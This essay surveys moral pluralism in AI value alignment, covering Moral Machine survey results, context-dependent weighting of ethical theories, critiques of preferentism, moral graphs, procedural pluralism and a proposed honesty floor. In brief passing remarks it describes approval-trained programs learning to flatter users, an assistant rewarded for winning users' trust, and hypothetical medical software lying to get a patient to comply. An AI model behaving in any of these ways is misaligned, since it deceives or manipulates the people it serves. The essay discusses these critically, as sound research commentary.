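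Particularists face a difficulty if they let reasons vary without limit from case to case. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) describes the view most of them accept, in which facts about an act give rise to reasons, each with a direction and a weight, and the reasons together make the act right or wrong. A weighted sum has much the same structure, since it gives each consideration a weight and adds them into a total. Berker argues that if no finite rule can capture either step, it is no longer clear what calling something a "reason" means. A statistical model with separate weights for every case has a similar problem, because it could reproduce any choices at all and so could not predict the next one.

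### Forty million decisions about a car

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016, was built to measure many moral factors at once. It showed people a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and asked what the car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, collected in ten languages.

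Each dilemma had two possible outcomes, and the software varied nine factors:

- whether the potential victims were humans or pets, and how many there were
- their age, gender, fitness and social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

People saw 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the software drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, so even this large sample averages fewer than two answers per dilemma.

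Awad and colleagues used a conjoint analysis to estimate one average effect for each factor, rather than a separate preference for each situation. For age, the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. Since the car spares one side or the other, people chose the young roughly three times out of four. They also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and saving more lives.

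An average effect can hide the kind of variation that Dancy describes. Suppose the difference in favour of the young were 0.80 when they crossed legally and 0.18 when they did not, with equal numbers of both dilemmas. The average would be 0.49, and a car that used it would favour the young too little in the first situation and too much in the second.

The experiment provides better evidence about differences between countries. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by their nine average effects. They found three clusters:

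- a Western one, containing North America and many European countries
- an Eastern one, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern one, made up of Latin American countries together with France and some territories with French ties.

The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. The Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. The same clusters appeared among participants who looked only at the pictures, so translation is unlikely to explain them. However, the researchers standardised the effects before grouping the countries, so the clusters show where each country stands relative to others but not how large the differences are.

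The preferences varied much more in size than in direction. People in nearly every country preferred to spare women. Among the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves, dividing them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences. The results therefore support weights that vary between populations, but give little support to reasons that change direction. They are not a strong test of Dancy's claim, because the published effects average over situations.

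People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues presume this is because people there see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. They may give less weight to obeying the law, or they may value it just as much but interpret the act differently, thinking that ignoring a crossing signal reveals little about a person in a city where everyone does it. Their answers to the dilemmas cannot show which explanation is right.

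Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants chose to take part and may not be representative of their countries. The dilemmas also gave the car complete information about who everyone was and who would die.

### When people may choose equal treatment

The dilemmas did not let people answer that the car should ignore a factor such as gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one factor at a time. About half had to choose which group the car should save. The rest could also answer that it should treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who had the third option chose equal treatment.

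The two results are compatible because a person can rank equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men last, and the forced question records only the order of the last two. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced answers would put a gap of about 1.96 between women and men, even though almost everybody wanted gender to have no weight.

The third option may have appealed to people partly because it was the only one that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it in a second study of 843 Americans, so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. It still received 92.6 per cent of answers for gender and 84.7 per cent for social status, but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 participants preferred a car that considered only matters such as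 the number of lives to one that also considered age, gender and status.

In a 2020 reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that people who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices, since every dilemma varied at least one other factor. If millions had done so, the average effect of age would have been close to zero. They also objected to the wording of the third option, arguing that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been just as accurate. Bigman and Gray's more neutral wording had already reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

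Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the website, where users could set a slider for each factor after 13 dilemmas, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, but not for species, number of lives, age or legal crossing. The result for social status differed from answers to the dilemmas, which had favoured people of higher status.

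Both sides' evidence therefore suggests that people do not want cars to judge pedestrians by gender, fitness or status. The remaining disagreement is mainly about age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people, while the slider users tended to favour the young. Each result has a weakness. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's forced choices, which may have influenced the final settings, and the 80 per cent comes from the study with the more flattering wording.

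A designer can avoid much of this trouble by first asking whether a factor should count at all, and only then how much. The same precaution applies to language models, whose rankings of countries can disappear when a question includes a neutral option. For age, the answer would also have legal consequences. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that any distinction based on personal features, including age, should be prohibited. Awad and colleagues warn that governments following this rule should expect a strong public reaction the first time a car sacrifices children.

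### Trust that varies with the act

Survey dilemmas also leave out most of the conditions under which a machine would have to act. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) proposes a way to add these conditions afterwards. Its model weighs whole ethical theories instead of single values. Each theory gives every act a score and has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that can represent the share of people who support the theory. The standard method multiplies each theory's score for an act by the theory's credence and adds up the results. Szabo and Modgil let the credence change with the situation and with the act.

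Some researchers give several reasons why the weight of a value should change with the situation. A theory that judges acts by their consequences deserves less trust when the machine has little time to predict them. A rule deserves less trust in a situation that its makers did not foresee, as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that is closed to vehicles.

The weight of a value can also depend on the available options. Suppose a car in a narrow tunnel can save three pedestrians only by crashing and killing its passenger, and people judge that it should. In a wider tunnel, the car could instead scrape along the wall, which would put the passenger at some risk and might seriously injure one pedestrian. Sacrificing the passenger may then go beyond what morality demands. A survey that offers only two outcomes would miss this effect.

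Their main example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that many patients will need if the blockade lasts, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot predicts that the blockade will last. It uses two theories:

- Act utilitarianism judges every act by its consequences. It scores the left room 1 and the right room 0.
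- Two-level utilitarianism follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it does not. It has a rule about saving lives, which applies to the patient, but no rule about insulin. It scores the left room 4 and the right room 3.

The credences are 0.6 and 0.4. The robot's computer is too weak for good forecasts, so any score that depends on a forecast gets a reliability of 0.1, while the score from the rule gets 1. Szabo and Modgil multiply each credence by the reliability, then rescale the results for each room so they add up to 1.

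| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: credence × reliability | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: credence × reliability | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| Rescaled credences | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Total | 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 4 = 2.20 | 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which is the unanimity condition from Arrow's theorem with theories in place of people. The violation could not occur if the credences were the same for both rooms, because the left room would then score higher on every term of the sum. Using the original credences for both, the left room wins by 2.2 to 1.2.

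Szabo and Modgil prove that the same problem can arise with any method of combining theories that meets two conditions. First, circumstances must be able to change the credences for each act freely. Second, whenever one theory scores an act higher than some theory scores another act, there must be credences that make the first act win.

### The likeness to Simpson's paradox

Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. As they describe admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into.

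The robot's numbers reproduce the effect. Suppose a hard department admits 10 per cent of women and no men, while an easy one admits 40 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men. If 60 per cent of women but only 13 per cent of men apply to the hard department, about 22 per cent of women and 26 per cent of men get in overall. The departments correspond to the theories, and the shares of applicants correspond to the credences.

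Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not a fault in their method. The comparison explains how the reversal arises, but it doesn't show that the robot should act on it. In the admissions example, a woman has a better chance than a man whichever department she chooses, so an applicant should rely on the departmental figures. By the same reasoning, the robot would follow the theories' unanimous verdict.

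A better defence is that both theories rank the left room higher because of the same unreliable forecast, so their agreement counts for less than it seems. But a program could allow for this by correcting the scores. Suppose the insulin would save 30 people if the blockade lasted and nobody otherwise, and the blockade has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting. The left room would then save three people on average and the right room one. If every theory still ranked the left room higher after such a correction, overruling that ranking would be hard to justify, and if some no longer did, there would be no violation.

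A more serious weakness of the method is that the result depends on where each theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores leaves 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, with the same gap between them. The totals become 1 and 0, and the robot goes to the left room. Moving a zero point never affects the ranking in an ordinary weighted sum, but it can when credences differ between acts, because the totals then change by different amounts. The method therefore requires scores whose zero points are comparable across theories, which the example doesn't provide.

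A designer could avoid both problems by adjusting the credences once for each situation and using them for every act in it. The model could then no longer represent a theory that is reliable about one room but not the other. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that their formulas describe how people allow for context or how a machine should.

### Separate value systems and revisable taxonomies

The simplest engineering answer is to keep a separate value system for each context. Abia and colleagues build this into their definition of a value, which applies to an act in a given context rather than to the act alone. A program can then use one set of judgements for choosing food and another for responding to a road accident. This handles changes in a value's meaning, weight and even direction. But it divides the data among the contexts, and Abia and colleagues note that how to define and relate contexts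 is still an open question. If a hospital has one value system for children and another for emergencies, someone must decide which applies to a child in an emergency. One compromise is to start every context with the same weights and change them only where there are enough answers to support a difference.

Osman and d'Inverno instead keep one general taxonomy and change how important its concepts are in each context. A context applies when its checkable properties are true. When a community finds a new meaning for a value, the designers add it to the general taxonomy, where other communities can adopt it. In one example, the single parents later adopt the even division of work that the other community introduced. They give it an importance of 0.7, alongside 0.8 for keeping requests in proportion to offers.

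This approach works best for changes in what a value means, because people can see and discuss the available meanings. Importance can be negative, so a concept can also count in favour of an act in one context and against it in another. But the algorithm needs the importance numbers for each context as input, and Osman and d'Inverno leave how to obtain them to future work. The taxonomy therefore organises the numbers without reducing how many a designer has to collect.

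### Asking again at the point of use

A program can avoid listing situations in advance if it asks people when a decision comes up. Szabo and Modgil imagine an assistant called PAL that suggests holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote to a user called Sally. After asking about carbon footprints, Sally leans towards Malaga. PAL points out that she has previously preferred places with better-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally answers that sustainability matters more this time, because the weather will be good and she will have little reason to stay in the hotel. PAL stores her answer for later.

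If PAL stored "Sally prefers sustainability to cost", it would give bad advice for a rainy weekend indoors. Storing Sally's reason is more useful, because it identifies the circumstance that made the hotel matter less. Even then, the assistant should not assume that the same reason will always apply. Dancy thinks people learn from earlier cases what might matter in a new one, and then check whether it does. An assistant could do the same by asking whether Sally expects to be outdoors most of the time.

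A car with failed brakes or a robot in a burning building cannot rely on asking again, so people have to settle those trade-offs beforehand. Asking again also does not remove the effects of wording. An assistant that mentions carbon before price may get a different answer from one that mentions price first, and a company that earns commission on hotels would have a reason to choose the order that earns it more. Showing Sally all the considerations together would help, as long as she can answer that a consideration should not count at all.

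## Whether preferences are the right evidence about morality

Suppose an assistant like PAL could ask every question at the right moment and in neutral wording, and everyone gave steady, honest answers. Its designers would know exactly what people favour, but they would still have to decide whether the assistant ought to act on those preferences.

### From what people favour to what is right

Preferences can be measured accurately without settling what is right. For example, a flawless survey of a small town might find that nine in ten residents want kidney transplant patients who moved there recently to wait behind everyone else. Even if the residents understood the facts and always gave the same answers, and software represented their preference precisely, that would not settle whether the hospital should put newcomers last.

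The philosopher David Hume argued that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. To get from the survey to a policy, the hospital needs a further premise, such as "we ought to do what most residents want". A second survey could show whether residents accept that premise, but the result would only be another fact about the residents.

Spizzirri applies the point to machine learning. Someone who picks one reply over another may be acting on a deep ethical commitment, a whim, a wish to fit in, a misunderstanding, or a plan to influence the system's later behaviour. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri holds that no amount of further data would show which motive produced it. This claim is too strong for whims, which repeated questions can expose, as the kidney studies did, but it is right about firm convictions, because a settled prejudice produces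 answers as steady as those from a settled principle.

Some methods assume that each person has a utility function and use data only to estimate it. Spizzirri argues that this assumption is a moral commitment, which the designers made before collecting any data.

### Judgements as evidence

Moral philosophers also start from people's judgements, because ethics has no instrument for checking them. Nearly everyone judges torture for fun wrong, and that counts against any theory that permits it. John Rawls proposed relying on considered judgements, which people make when they are calm, know the relevant facts and have nothing to gain. We then adjust our principles and judgements until they fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. On this view survey answers are evidence about morality, but some are much better evidence than others. The townspeople gain from putting newcomers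 last, so their answers would count for little.

Asking more people makes the majority's answer more reliable only under certain conditions. Suppose a moral question has a right answer and each person has a 55 per cent chance of finding it, independently of the others. A result of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet implies that the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each person's chance is 45 per cent, the majority in the larger group will be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. Independence also fails when people grew up with the same prejudice. Researchers can't tell from a survey which of these situations applies, because they would need to know the right answer already.

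Most people in many societies once accepted slavery. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a record of preferences would show the later rejection of slavery as an arbitrary shift, because the record contains no reasons. Anyone who wants to treat judgements as evidence therefore has to collect the reasons for them too.

### Legitimacy as well as truth

Another defence of surveys is that when a hospital or a city exercises power over people who disagree about morality, those people have a claim to some say in the rules. This defence does not depend on surveys tracking moral truth, so it holds even if an expert knows better.

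LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a matter of governance for this reason, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. A system can fail because its formal objective is wrong, because people cannot see what it is doing, or because it serves some people's goals at others' expense. Predictive policing can fail in all three ways. Developers train the software on biased arrest records, the bias is hard to see from outside, and the communities it affects most are least able to get it corrected.

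A survey gives people only a limited say, since respondents cannot reject the question, bargain with one another or appeal against the result. A designer looking for evidence about morality should discount careless and self-interested answers, while one who wants legitimacy has to count everyone's. Designers should therefore decide which purpose the survey serves before discarding any answers.

### Ninety-four papers on alignment

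Many researchers never address these questions, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026). They started with four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Three of the six authors work at Google Research or Google DeepMind.

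Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines value and whether it treats values as fixed. Each question had two possible answers plus "not applicable". The annotators discussed only some of their disagreements.

| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators' agreement on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
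| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Does not say whose values it means | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between annotators at around 85 per cent, but the figures they list for individual questions average 70 per cent. The headline finding about definitions is among the less certain ones, while the finding about preferences is firmer. Annotators agreed about definitions 75 per cent of the time, which is only a little better than the 68 per cent expected if each had marked four papers in five, chosen at random, as having "no definition".

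Annotators agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper was monist or pluralist, and the categories may partly explain why. Smart and colleagues class Schwartz's theory as ultimately monist because people resolve conflicts by ranking their values, but ranking the theory's ten values doesn't reduce them to one.

The choice of starting papers also makes this result more likely, because papers that cite work on learning from human feedback will mostly use preferences. Osman and d'Inverno, by contrast, compared ten definitions of value before proposing their taxonomy. The percentages therefore describe mainstream chatbot training up to 2024 better than all research on values.

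A paper that improves an algorithm for fitting comparisons may not need to define value, but the lack of a definition matters when researchers go on to call the result aligned with human values. OpenAI was more careful in one of the four starting papers, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, where it described its target as the preferences of a specific group, mostly its own labellers and researchers.

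### The critique of preferentism

The fullest case against letting preferences stand in for values comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They break preferentism down into four claims:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should do the same.
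- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as well as it can.
- It is aligned with many people if it does this for their combined preferences.

The usual version of the first claim makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to e^(β*U*), where *U* is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If A is one point better than B, the person chooses A 73 per cent of the time. The person would also choose A 73 per cent of the time if B were one point better and β were −1, meaning that they tend to pick the worse option. No number of observed choices would be enough to distinguish these two cases.

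The perverse chooser is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, so a program should give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. This is close to Rawls's preference for considered judgements.

Their objection to the second claim is that expected utility theory explains how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. For example, it gives no guidance on how much an animal's life matters. They respond to the third claim by pointing out that preferences change, sometimes for bad reasons. People who live with oppression may come to want less, and a program that satisfied their reduced wants would help to keep them oppressed.

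The fourth claim depends on what the researchers asked. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Their answers measure only enjoyment, so a developer who also cares about fairness to writers might give copyright holders a veto. Likewise, if most annotators fail to notice an antisemitic trope, a majority vote will label it harmless.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to keep using preference data, but as evidence of the norms that suit a system's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, let the user's values develop without manipulation, and refuse to harm others. Chatbot developers already do part of this, since they often ask annotators whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than whether they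 personally like it.

In Li's medical example, nurses may focus on caring for the whole person and speaking up for patients, while physicians focus on diagnosis and treatment. Both groups accept the same four principles of medical ethics, but pooling their preferences would hide the difference between their roles.

The people affected are supposed to negotiate these norms, ideally arriving at standards that none of them could reasonably reject. Where they cannot agree, each group could run its own system if this does little harm to others. Developers could also use norms they think people would accept. This is easier than real negotiation, but the developers have to guess the views of people who are absent. The norms for a role can also conflict with one another, as the four medical principles did over the catheter, and may then not determine which option is better.

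Another difficulty is that many roles are inherited. The traditional norms for a servant or a wife served other people's interests, so a role's norms need a moral defence beyond the fact that people accept them. Requiring that nobody could "reasonably" reject a norm provides that defence, but again raises the question of whose judgement decides what is reasonable. The proposal's clearest advantage is practical, since patients and doctors can argue about a page of rules for triage software, which they could hardly do with the numbers inside a reward model.

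### What people attend to when they act on a value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out why people chose as they did, and that written principles are often too vague to supply those reasons. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours may be looking for connection, but the company records only a preference for scrolling. Economists try to correct for this by excluding choices made under addiction or with poor information, but they cannot use preference data to decide what counts as addiction.

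Principles in plain language, such as the constitutions that some developers write for chatbots, by contrast name values without defining precisely what the words mean. A moderation program with a vague rule against offensive language, for example, might ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" instead. In philosophy, a thick concept such as cruelty or honesty both describes and evaluates, whereas "good" only evaluates. A thick model should distinguish lasting values from cravings and fads, represent values that people hold collectively, and include enough of the reasons behind values to guide decisions in new situations.

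One format describes a value by what people attend to when they act on it. Suppose two doctors both say they value autonomy. The first checks whether the patient has signed the consent form. The second notices whether the patient asks questions, hesitates, or looks at a relative before answering. The doctors might give autonomy the same weight, but software built on the second description would have something to look for when a patient signs without understanding.

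Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman used this format in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviewed people about how a chatbot should respond in a particular situation and wrote a card for each person summarising what they would attend to. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one card's value to another's had become wiser about that situation. The cards and judgements form a moral graph, a network whose arrows point towards the values people consider wiser.

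"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" reports a trial of moral graph elicitation, a method that maps which values participants consider wiser than others. The trial used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, one of them about abortion advice. About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had selected these people as experts.

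This is better evidence about morality than a choice alone, because participants judged which value was wiser after describing their own. But approval of a process does not show that its results are right, and three questions in one country are a small test. The arrows also depend on votes, so they could form a circle like the one among security, freedom and tradition. *Full-Stack Alignment*, whose lead authors include the same three researchers, describes thick models as still mostly theoretical.

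A description of what to attend to can also go out of date. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that always obtains explicit consent, but whose users trust it because its training rewarded it for winning their trust. A designer who wrote "check that the user has agreed" before such assistants existed would not have thought to ask how the user came to agree.

### Authority over the categories

Someone also has to choose the categories in which people describe their values. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes outcome pluralism from procedural pluralism. Outcome pluralism concerns what a system produces, and includes offering several views or matching a population's answers. Procedural pluralism gives the people affected authority over the categories, the evidence, the way of combining judgements, and later revisions.

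Mushkani's main example is a two-year project on public spaces that involved 30 community organisations. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops consolidated into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The researchers collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, used majority votes to label the preferred image in each pair, and trained an image generator on the results. People chose its images over the original model's more often than the reverse, but their answers were often neutral.

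A neutral answer could mean that the picture showed too little, that its advantages and drawbacks balanced, or that the person rejected the comparison. Majority voting also removes dissent. If three people call a square inviting and two find it threatening, the program receives only the answer "inviting".

Mushkani uses the term "ontological flattening" for turning a contested idea into a fixed technical category that the people affected cannot challenge. Reducing 634 concepts to six criteria is acceptable simplification rather than flattening if the designers limit what they use the criteria for, explain their choices, keep a record of disagreement, and let people appeal. The workshops gave participants some influence over the six criteria, so the greater concern is whether anyone can reopen them once the system is in use.

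Mushkani proposes an audit that checks whether the categories can be changed, whose knowledge counted, who had authority, whether testing preserved disagreement, and who remains responsible after launch. Nobody has validated the audit, and its three example projects do not test whether sharing authority improves decisions. Li adds that participation takes time and organisation, which disadvantaged groups may lack, so it could widen existing inequalities.

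The approaches lead to different actions. For example, a city might find that most residents rate squares without benches as safer because homeless people sleep on benches.

| Approach | What the city does next | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy preferences | Removes the benches | People who need to rest lose out to the majority |
| Follow norms for the role | Asks what a planner owes to everyone who uses the square | People dispute what the planner's role is |
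| Use structured values | Asks what residents look for when they judge a square safe | Residents explain their fears carefully and are still unfair |
| Share authority | Lets people who use the benches challenge "safety" as a criterion | The best-organised group wins |

### How far pluralism reaches

Few pluralists think that every value deserves a place in the program. Isaiah Berlin held that ultimate values can conflict, but he also thought that human ends are finite in number and that others must be able to understand them as ends a human being could pursue. He imagined people who worship trees simply because the trees are made of wood. If these people say nothing about spirits, fertility or beauty, and can only repeat that the trees are wood, we don't know what they mean.

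Requiring values to be intelligible excludes very little. Berlin detested Nazi values but thought that someone with enough false beliefs could come to hold them, which makes them intelligible. A designer who wants to exclude persecution needs a stricter test.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a floor that no user's or culture's values may override. The system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Pluralism applies above the floor, to language, tone, local conventions and any trade-off between values that respects the constraints.

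The constraints remove forbidden actions before the system scores the rest. If no permitted action remains, the system refuses. Suppose a doctor's software could get a patient to keep taking a drug by exaggerating its benefits. If the software chose actions by a weighted sum, it might lie because the patient would recover. Under this proposal, it may choose what to emphasise but may not say anything false, however good the result.

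Kazeev and Phan argue that preferences are a poor guide to minimum moral standards because people say they want accuracy and then reward replies that agree with them. A program trained on approval therefore learns to flatter. Where people regard bribery as normal, a program that followed local preferences would help arrange bribes.

One objection is that someone must decide what the floor includes. Kazeev and Phan answer that its parts can be tested without relying on anyone's approval. For instance, researchers can score forecasts against events, or check whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. Such tests can show whether a system meets a standard, but not whether the floor should include that standard, or why it should include honesty but not kindness. Kazeev and Phan also describe the floor as what people want from AI when they reflect, so it still depends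 on people's considered judgements.

They accept that outside pressure will affect how strictly developers enforce it. An assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch, because companies would abandon one that refused to do any selling, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. When a law requires an omission, as the European "right to be forgotten" does, they would comply and disclose the omission where possible. When a government requires a model to assert a falsehood, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

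People may also agree on the word "honesty" but disagree about what it requires. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of answers, and no other value reached a quarter. But some people wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about whether an AI should have guardrails at all.

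The percentages are approximate, since two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. Someone who doesn't mention truthfulness in a few sentences may also still object to lying. The results give some support for including truthfulness among the minimum requirements, but they don't settle what counts as truthful. If relatives ask a hospital's software not to tell a dying patient the prognosis, some people would call its silence deceit and others tact.

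Kazeev and Phan reject negotiated norms as a substitute for the floor, because people with unacceptable values could use the negotiation to get those values approved. In the town with the kidney survey, for example, established residents could agree to put newcomers last if no one else took part in the negotiation. But if a few researchers set the floor, everyone else could complain that they had no say.

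One compromise is to bind the program to the floor in every decision but let people amend the floor through a slow public process, as many countries do with their constitutions. This would also address Spizzirri's warning that a specification becomes dangerous once nobody can revise it. Somebody would still have to decide who may help amend the floor. A survey could not settle that, because its result would depend on whether it included the newcomers.
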